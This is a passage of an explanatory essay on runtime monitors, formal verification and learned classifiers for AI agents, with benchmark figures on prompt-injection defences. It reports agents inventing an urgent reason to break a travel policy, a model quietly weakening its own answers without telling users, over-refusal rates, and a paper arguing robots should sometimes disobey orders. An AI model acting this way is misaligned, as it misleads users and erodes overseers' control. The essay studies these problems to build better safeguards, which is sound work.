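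Progent writes new rules for each task. A language model reads the user's request and lists the tool calls the task needs, and the monitor blocks everything else. If the agent finds during the task that the user's name on the chat service Slack is "alice", the model can narrow the rule for messages to that one recipient. If the model's update would allow something new, a logic solver detects this and the change needs approval. AgentDojo tests agents with emails, web pages and other data that contain planted instructions. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks in these tests from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent with little loss of useful work.

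*Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports less favourable results. On the paper's own benchmark, Progent blocked 97.7 per cent of attacks, but utility, the measure of legitimate work that still goes through, dropped to 69.2 per cent. The paper also tested CaMeL, a 2025 design that fixes the agent's sequence of steps from the user's request, so that text the agent reads later cannot change it. On a second benchmark, CaMeL blocked 99.3 per cent of attacks with a utility of 31.0 per cent and took 26.6 seconds per run, while Progent blocked 88.4 per cent with a utility of 93.7 per cent and took 4.26 seconds. These figures come from the developers of a competing system, but the pattern is plausible, because a design that isolates the agent more strictly also blocks more of what the agent legitimately needs.

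General rules not fitted to the task block far more. When Kekatos and colleagues applied their five rules to AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the rules fired on 70.1 per cent of successful attacks and 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. If a company had one successful attack for every 1,000 ordinary tasks, it would get about 418 false alarms for each real one. In the banking tasks, the rules fired on 79.2 per cent of harmless runs, because a banking agent's job is to make payments.

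A more specific rule fired only if the recipient of a transfer had never appeared in the earlier account data. Compared with a rule against all unapproved payments, it reduced false alarms in banking from 44 to 24 per cent of harmless runs, but it also reduced detection from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. It still stops the first payment to every new supplier.

### Checking the plan before the agent acts

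A monitor that checks only the next call may let the agent start something it cannot finish within the rules. *CaMeLoT* (2026) therefore checks the agent's whole plan before the agent begins. This approach reproduced 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL enforces on AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts that become available only while the agent is working.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, combine both checks. One of their examples is an airline's rule that an agent may cancel a reservation only if the passenger has not yet flown any part of it. As a formula over the record of calls, this reads:

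> For every call c that cancels a reservation, there is an earlier call c′ that checked the same reservation and returned "no flights flown".

Soteria then works as follows:

1. A language model writes a plan with steps and branches, such as "look up the reservation, check whether any flight has been flown, and cancel if none has".
2. A program verifier called Dafny checks every path through the plan. Each call must meet the conditions of its tool, the plan must never get stuck, and every path must obey the rules.
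3. If the check fails, the model receives the reason and tries again, up to eight times.
4. While the agent works, a monitor tests each call against the rules and blocks any violation. The agent can then look in the plan for another way forward.

Checking the plan can also enforce some liveness rules, which a shield that intervenes only at the last moment cannot. One such rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, so the verifier accepts a plan only if every path to a successful end includes this step.

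With the monitor running, the agents never broke a rule across 207 tasks and four language models. In a test on the airline tasks with plan verification but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini still broke rules in 20 per cent of tasks, because it did not always follow its plan and some plans failed verification. The next table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models, though newer models have since overtaken it.

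| Benchmark | Completed without a guardrail | Of all tasks, completed without a violation | Completed with Soteria | Cost per task, without and with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 and $0.80 |
| Retail orders | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 and $0.64 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with files and documents) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 and $0.43 |

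In the airline and shop tasks, the plan made the agent both safer and more capable, at roughly double the cost. On Toolathlon, the agent finished fewer tasks than it did without a guardrail, but it finished more without breaking a rule. The gains were largest where a written policy already set out standard procedures, and an agent is least open-ended in those settings.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, apply the game-based shields described earlier to agents that follow a company manual. A rule for business trips forbids any booking until the agent has checked the distance:

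¬booking W distance_checked

W means the left side must hold until the right side becomes true. If the distance is under 500 kilometres, another rule forbids flights on that route. At each point in the game, the algorithm marks which calls are unsafe and which would advance the task.

The manual also allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat. In tests without the shield, agents often invented an urgent reason. A solver can check the rule's logic exactly, but something else has to judge whether a reason in an email is urgent. In MENTOR, a second language model reads the task and the tools' replies and turns them into labels for the solver. If it labels a trip to a trade fair as urgent, the shield allows the business-class seat because every formula is satisfied.

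### Proofs about the code, measurements of the judgement

VeriGuard has the same division of labour. A language model writes a policy as a short program, together with conditions that the program must satisfy. A verifier called Nagini then proves a statement of the form

{C_pre} p {C_post}

The proof guarantees that if condition C_pre is true before program p runs, C_post is true afterwards. When the agent proposes an action, a language model reads the situation and fills in the program's inputs, such as the user's role or the recipient of a message. The proof does not cover whether those inputs are correct.

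On a benchmark that bars certain users from certain actions on websites, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99 per cent of the forbidden actions, and 91.3 per cent of the actions it blocked were forbidden. These errors occurred even though the policy programs had passed verification. Either the model misread a situation or the program did not express the intended rule.

VeriGuard's record against attacks doesn't show that the proof helps either. No attack succeeded against it on the benchmark behind the earlier table, but none succeeded against a simpler defence that just asked a language model whether each action was allowed. VeriGuard's advantage was a higher task completion rate, 63.3 per cent compared with 40.2 per cent for the simpler defence on Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the verifier.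 A benchmark with a limited set of attacks may be too easy to show what a proof adds.

Progent's theorem also has to be kept apart from its test results. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Progent accepts a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The agent's permissions can therefore never grow without approval. But in the main test, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approves every request, so the permissions could grow whenever the model proposed an expansion. The 1.0 per cent therefore measures how well a language model wrote the policies. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6 per cent of the updates needed review. The theorem still does not establish that the first policy was right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the same criticism,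 that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies.

Soteria's perfect score instead arises because the team counts violations of the same formulas that the monitor enforces. The monitor blocks every call that would violate one, so if it works, it must score 100 per cent with any language model. The score shows that the enforcement works, but not that the formulas express what the airline wants. While auditing their results, He and colleagues found some wrongly encoded rules and some missing ones, and corrected them.

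*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to extract rules from policy documents, and weights each rule because some may be wrong. The monitor compares how well the situation fits the weighted rules with and without the proposed action, and allows the action if the difference is above a threshold. ShieldAgent identified 90.1 per cent of the violated rules, with false alarms in 4.8 per cent of cases. These are measured rates and could change with a different agent or different documents.

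Some developers state this limit themselves. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that agents propose to cloud systems. The gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but confidence in the meaning of a change "remains probabilistic and calibration-dependent". *ADMITBench* (2026) tests language models' advice for industrial plants. It borrows Simplex's separation between an untrusted adviser and an independent check, but states that it does not inherit the formal guarantees. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball and colleagues show under standard cryptographic assumptions that filters outside a language model face computational barriers to preventing harmful content.

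### Learning the state instead of writing it down

If engineers cannot list the state variables, a neural network might learn them. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy try this for robots in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025). They focus on harms such as spilling a drink, which people can easily recognise in a picture but can hardly write as an inequality.

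Their filter uses a world model, a network that compresses what the robot observes into a list of numbers, z, and predicts how these numbers change after each action. The space of such lists is called a latent space. From imagined sequences of actions, a second network learns a function Q(z, a), which estimates how safe the robot can remain if it takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The backup action is the one with the highest value:

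π(z) = the action a that maximises Q(z, a)

This has the same structure as the filter in the racing simulator, except that the state is also learned. It provides substitutes for three of the missing ingredients: a state, a model and a backup.

To measure the substitutes' accuracy, the researchers returned to the problem of a car that must avoid an obstacle. It has so few state variables that a computer can calculate the true safe set on a grid, so they could compare the learned filter with the right answer. They could not do this for a spilled drink, because its true safe set can't be calculated. The method can therefore be tested most rigorously on simple problems, where it is least needed because the grid calculation already solves them.

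This method would be even harder to apply to the company's agent. A robot can collect thousands of examples of objects that fall or spill, and the physics doesn't change. An agent's world model would have to learn how customers, suppliers and software respond to its messages, and those responses change, partly because of what agents do. Someone would also have to label enough examples of misleading messages, and would again have to decide what counts as misleading.

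### Is writing the proof still the difficult part?

Few safety proofs exist, and until recently their reputation for being slow and expensive to write seemed a good reason. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that the mathematician, Levent Alpöge, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed the result by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*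 (2026).

The Riemann hypothesis is the one-line claim that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a known series at the negative even numbers, have a real part of ½. Mathematicians have agreed on what this means for more than a century. To trust a proof of it in Lean, they have to check that it proves the right statement, but they can leave the steps to a computer. The company's engineers can write a similarly precise statement of the payment limit, but not of what counts as misleading a customer. Until they can define misleading a customer that precisely, even an AI that can prove almost anything can't help them verify that rule.

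Teams that build agent monitors already spend more time on specification than on proof. In Soteria's airline tests, the verifier accepted 65 of 68 plans within the permitted number of attempts, without human help. People spent a few hours on each benchmark, mostly reading the policy and checking the formulas. The policies in these benchmarks were short enough to express in 24 to 41 formulas. The verifier cannot settle every statement, but the errors the team had to correct were wrong or missing rules in the specification.

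A correct proof can also make a poor specification hard to notice. *MAGS* (2026), in which AI agents write programs together with machine-checked proofs of safety, adds two tests. The first looks for dangers that the formal description left out. The second runs the program on ordinary tasks, since rules that stop a program from doing anything useful can also make it provably safe. For example, a monitor that blocked every email could be proved to stop an agent from misleading customers by email.

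Making proofs easier to produce could make a large difference to machines whose specifications are already good. None of the train and surgery proofs described earlier covers the installed code. Extending them to that code would take long, exact work on rounding errors, memory and timing, which is the kind of work an AI prover can take on. With a stronger prover, engineers might also replace Kabra and colleagues' simplified braking formulas with more exact ones, so that trains could brake later without losing the guarantee. Engineers would still have to measure how well trains brake on wet rails.

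For the company's agent, the same tools could verify the code that adds up payments, checks permissions and blocks calls. AI can also help write the specifications. In MENTOR, one language model translates the manual into formulas, another invents test cases and labels them as allowed or forbidden, and the two revise their work wherever they disagree. Anand and colleagues expect this to become more reliable as models improve, but note that agreement does not prove the formulas capture every requirement. Both models might make the same mistake, or the manual might not cover the case. The company, its customers and perhaps a court would have to decide whether the remark about the premium plan counts as misleading.

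## Can a learned monitor give a guarantee, and should it overrule people?

In a Simplex design, engineers verify a simple monitor instead of the complicated controller. But nobody knows how to write a simple monitor that recognises a misleading email or a request for help with a biological weapon, so developers train a neural network to do it. The monitor is then about as hard to verify as the AI or the person it overrules.

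A learned monitor breaks the induction behind the earlier proofs. A Simplex monitor passes a command only after calculating that the next state is in the safe set, whereas a learned monitor passes a command it rates as probably harmless. If it misses one dangerous command in 100, the chance that it stops all of 300 dangerous commands is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

### World model, specification and verifier

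One way to recover a guarantee is to demand a proof that something simpler than the AI can check. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from these components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects the world outside it;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
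- a verifier, which certifies that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

The example of the car and the wall already has a world model (the equations of motion), a specification (the distance stays above zero) and a proof (by induction). Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for AI systems as capable as people. Their world model has to cover every future effect that matters to safety, and overestimate the danger where it cannot be exact. The specification should express the risks that a society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.

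The strongest guarantee is a proof for all inputs, as in the car example. A reliable upper limit on the probability of harm is weaker, and an estimate of that limit, which becomes accurate only as the computer spends more time on it, is weaker still.

Dalrymple and colleagues think that tests alone cannot provide this kind of confidence, because testers may miss the dangerous input. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users got round its safety precautions within a day. Even a clean test record is limited evidence. If a driverless car covers a million miles without a failure, Dalrymple and colleagues write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 per cent chance of covering that distance without one. The record also becomes less relevant if other drivers start to behave more aggressively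 around driverless cars.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, one of the paper's 17 authors, describes a way to remove the learned part. An automated method analyzed a neural network trained to add numbers and rewrote its algorithm as Python code. His team then used the verifier Dafny to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including numbers that were not in the network's training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and addition is far easier to specify than a dangerous request. He still wants the law to ban human-level AI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as it bans the sale of medicines without them.

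### What became of the gatekeeper

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. In early 2024, ARIA planned to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", in effect a runtime monitor that checks proofs.

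The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models would probably soon acquire many of the same abilities. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million for specialised AI to an open-source toolkit that helps AI agents write proofs.

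ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page says the programme's original plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that ARIA now considers this assumption false. A gatekeeper protects much less if people can use an equally dangerous model without one.

ARIA also cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems and put cybersecurity first. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. The aims include containing AI agents and protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, which ends in late 2027. Her plan still includes the Simplex design as a possible later application.

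### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI accept that proofs work for code, but doubt that anyone can supply the world model that the guarantees depend on. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal methods to check part of the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The check ruled out certain design errors, but not a defective transistor or a failure elsewhere in the landing.

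Proving safety is even harder in biology. A proof that a DNA synthesis machine could never make anything harmful to people would require a model of how any DNA sequence might affect the human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, which had been stripped down to the minimum. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proofs would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". AI may shorten that considerably, but building the model would also require measurements of the body. When scientists at Google mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the data came to 1.4 petabytes.

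Even a perfect proof applies only to the software it describes, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot check which software is running on the server. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems.

Supporters reply that engineers can require an AI to design a program so that a proof is possible, and to deliver the proof with it, instead of trying to verify whatever the AI produces. A small trusted checker then accepts or rejects the result, so nobody has to trust the AI. This works well for properties of the program itself, such as never revealing a password, but less well for its effects on everything else. To prove that a program will never trigger a fault in another company's server, engineers would need a description of that server, including the faults nobody has found.

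Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a replacement for other safety work or for generally capable AI, which he thinks would outcompete it. ARIA has shifted funding towards cybersecurity, where the two sides agree most, but it attributes the change to the speed of AI progress rather than to these objections.

### Acting on the most alarming plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to limit risk when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. It assumes that the correct theory is one of a set of candidates. Combining all their predictions could let the wrong theories outweigh the correct one. Using the highest estimate of harm from any candidate would never underestimate the danger, but one overly pessimistic theory could then block every action. The paper's compromise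 is to use the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

Bayesian statistics represents a theory's plausibility as a number. Each theory starts with a prior, its weight before any data arrive. The monitor multiplies each prior by the probability of the data under that theory, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The new weight is the theory's posterior. Each theory also predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. The following values are invented for illustration.

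| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm under this theory | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1% | 0.0090 |
| B | 0.09 | 30% | 0.0270 |
| C | 0.01 | 95% | 0.0095 |

A monitor that averages over the theories adds up the products and estimates the risk at about 4.6 per cent. This is below the limit of 5 per cent, so it allows the action. Bengio and colleagues' first cautious monitor instead picks theory B, which has the largest product, and blocks the action because B's estimate of the risk is 30 per cent.

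They prove that this estimate eventually stops being too low, provided that the true theory has a prior probability above zero and the observations are independent samples from one unchanging source. The theorem does not establish how much data this takes. If C were true, the monitor in the table would still be underestimating the risk.

Observations are rarely independent when a machine's own actions affect what it sees next. For that case, Bengio and colleagues use a list of plausible theories:

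1. The monitor sorts the theories by posterior, from highest to lowest.
2. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those above it.
3. It takes the highest probability of harm that any theory on the list predicts.
4. It blocks the action if this probability exceeds a limit, C.

With α = 0.05, the monitor in the example keeps A and B and estimates 30 per cent. With α = 0.005, it also keeps C and estimates 95 per cent. The theorem concerns the choice of α. If

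α < δ · P(true theory)

where P(true theory) is the prior of the true theory, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the monitor never underestimates the risk of any action, however long it runs.

On average, 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory doesn't rise as data arrive, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. The posterior of the true theory therefore never falls below δ times its prior, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Since all posteriors add up to 1, this is enough to keep the true theory on the list, so the highest estimate on the list is at least as high as the true theory's own.

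### The price of not knowing the truth

This guarantee requires the correct theory to be among the candidates, though no one has to know which one it is. A theory with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the data show. Designers can reduce the risk of leaving out the correct theory by including more theories, but each then gets a smaller prior. With 1,000 equally weighted theories and δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.00005, so a theory that holds only one part in 20,000 of the total posterior can be enough to block an action.

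Bengio and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten features that are either on or off. A hidden list determines which features count, and a lever's average reward is the number of those features it has on. Each pull adds random noise to the reward. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the round ends. The most profitable levers are therefore also the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. An agent gets up to 25 pulls and learns from each reward. The team ran 10,000 rounds with each monitor and varied the limit C.

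| Monitor | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Knows the hidden list | Almost no explosions with a strict limit, but many with a limit of 10 per cent |
| Averages over all theories | No explosions with a strict limit, frequent ones with a looser limit |
| Uses the theory with the largest product | Very cautious, although the observations are not independent as its theorem requires |
| Uses a list with α close to 0 | Rejects almost every action, so few explosions and little reward |
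| Uses a list with α close to 1 | Seldom rejects an action, so frequent explosions |

Even with perfect knowledge, the 10 per cent limit did not prevent explosions, because the risk accumulates with each pull. If every pull carried a 10 per cent risk, the machine would explode in about 93 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁵) of full-length rounds of 25 pulls. The shields that checked each action separately had the same weakness.

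At middling values of α, the list did about as well as simple averaging. But the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists all have the same prior, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any α above about 0.001. Above that value, the monitor still often overestimated the risk, but mostly for the safer actions. With a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion.

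Bengio and colleagues name overcaution as an open problem. A theory may fit any amount of data and still classify a harmless action as harmful. They suggest that a mentor could show the agent harmless behaviour, but this again requires a person who knows which actions are harmless.

The experiment used only 1,024 theories, so a computer could update their probabilities exactly. A working monitor would need a set of theories rich enough to describe customers, software and laboratories, which a computer cannot update exactly. Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to estimate the posteriors instead, but the theorem does not cover the networks' errors. The proof for the filter in the racing simulator had the same gap.

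### Monitors that already refuse requests

AI companies already use learned monitors without such a bound. Anthropic uses monitors called classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its researchers write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed. For example, Claude may help with college chemistry homework but not with making banned chemicals. An AI model then uses these rules to generate examples for training the classifiers.

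*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) its successor. The table compares them using figures from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

| | First generation | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Design | One classifier for the user's input, another for the model's output | A cheap probe checks every exchange, and a stronger system judges the suspicious ones |
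| Measured protection | Successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

The newer system's probe reads values the model already computes internally as it writes, so it adds little computation. The stronger system combines this probe with a classifier that reads both sides of the conversation together. The probe only passes suspicious exchanges on for a second check, so it can be oversensitive without causing many refusals.

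For every million harmless requests, the older system would have refused about 3,800 extra and the newer one about 500. The two protection figures are harder to compare because the 4.4 per cent comes from an automated evaluation, while the 198,000 attempts came from people who spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the newer system. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, none of them found a method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

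This is strong test evidence, but a proof about all commands would cover the worst request as well as the average one. If the 198,000 attempts were independent random samples, one success would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate above about one in 42,000. But people who want a forbidden answer don't choose requests at random. Someone who finds a request that works can send it again, and its success rate may be close to 100 per cent. The tests also covered only one version of the classifier and one version of the model, so a change to either calls for new tests.

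### A fallback to a weaker model

Anthropic uses the classifiers with its newer models in a way that resembles Simplex. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system usually passes it to an older, less capable model instead of refusing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that at launch this happened to almost all biology questions. Anthropic accepted many false positives because its tests had found that the model could give someone trying to make biological weapons "significant uplift". Some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless work.

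In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85 per cent fewer biology-related fallbacks, with most of the reduction in everyday questions about health and education. That figure doesn't measure how much protection remains. The older model is also a weaker backup than full braking, because Anthropic relies on that model's limited ability to help with a weapon, whereas engineers can prove that a stationary car stays where it is.

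At first, Anthropic's Fable 5 limited its own effectiveness on requests about developing advanced AI models without notifying the user. After an outcry, the company apologised in June 2026 and made these interventions visible, as Willison recorded on his weblog. If a veto is hidden, people cannot tell a weak answer from an overruled request, so they cannot object or look for help elsewhere. According to Anthropic's support pages, classifiers now check every request to Fable 5.2. Most flagged requests visibly go to a weaker model, but the system blocks some outright, which makes it a hard protection for the user.

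### When a disobedient machine does better

A machine might refuse a dangerous request to protect other people, but it might also disobey someone for that person's own good. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) compares two robots that take orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. One is obedient and carries out each order. The other uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, and acts on that estimate.

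A simplified example shows how disobedience can help. Suppose a driver always prefers the same one of two routes, but gives the wrong order 20 per cent of the time. A car that always obeys takes the preferred route 80 per cent of the time. After five orders, a car that follows the majority of them takes it about 94 per cent of the time. This car sometimes disobeys the latest order, usually to the driver's benefit.

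Now suppose that the driver prefers the coastal route on dry days and the inland route on wet ones, but the car's model of the driver does not include the weather. After four dry days it rains, and the driver asks for the inland route. The car treats this as a slip and takes the coastal route. Over many such weeks, it would choose the right route on the wet day only 15 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the obedient car, even though the driver makes no more mistakes than before. The car combines orders given in different weather as if they reflected a single preference, so each extra dry day would make it more confident in the coastal route and more likely to choose wrongly when it rains.

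Milli and colleagues find more generally that a robot obeys too little when its model lacks something that matters to the person. A robot whose model includes irrelevant details obeys more, and still does better than one that always obeys. In the example, a car that kept separate records for each colour of shirt the driver wore would have fewer orders to compare, so it would more often follow the latest one. They so recommend giving robots a more complex model when in doubt.

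They also propose checking how a robot responds to its first order. A robot that infers a person's preferences by picking those that best explain their orders should almost always obey the first one, because it has no earlier orders to weigh against it. If it would disobey, its model probably lacks something, and it should defer to the person.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, because a robot with a perfect model can always do better than a blindly obedient one. A perfect model is a demanding condition, since a learned monitor may lack information that the person has, as with Inagaki's driver and the petrol tanker, and give no sign of it. Milli and colleagues themselves think a self-driving car should certainly give way when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in the snow.

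### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about how much decision-making power people should give to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand such power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. She described the debate as being about whether people should step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". She also reported Anthropic's statement that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

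Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke up for human control. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) summarises their remarks as warnings against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied the same day that he believes people should surrender their free will, saying "it's absurd to suggest that I do" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks on the subject, which Axios had cited.

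Amodei also separated government by AI, which he opposes, from AI that carries out a task. His examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. He said that giving AI more freedom in such tasks is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives". But he thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, to protect jobs and to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI by itself.

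He accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him. These men all lead businesses that compete for the same customers, and Anthropic had gone public the week before, so each had a commercial reason to present his company as the one that keeps people in charge.

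Amodei's distinction is easy to apply to a train's emergency brake. The brake overrules the driver, but people chose the limit it enforces and can change it. Anthropic's classifiers are less clear-cut, because its staff write the rules but a network determines how they apply to cases nobody foresaw. An AI that chose for itself which risks a society should accept would be governing in Amodei's sense, even if it only vetoed commands. Dalrymple and colleagues would leave that choice to collective deliberation, and Ammann's programme includes research on how people who disagree about risk could agree on a specification.
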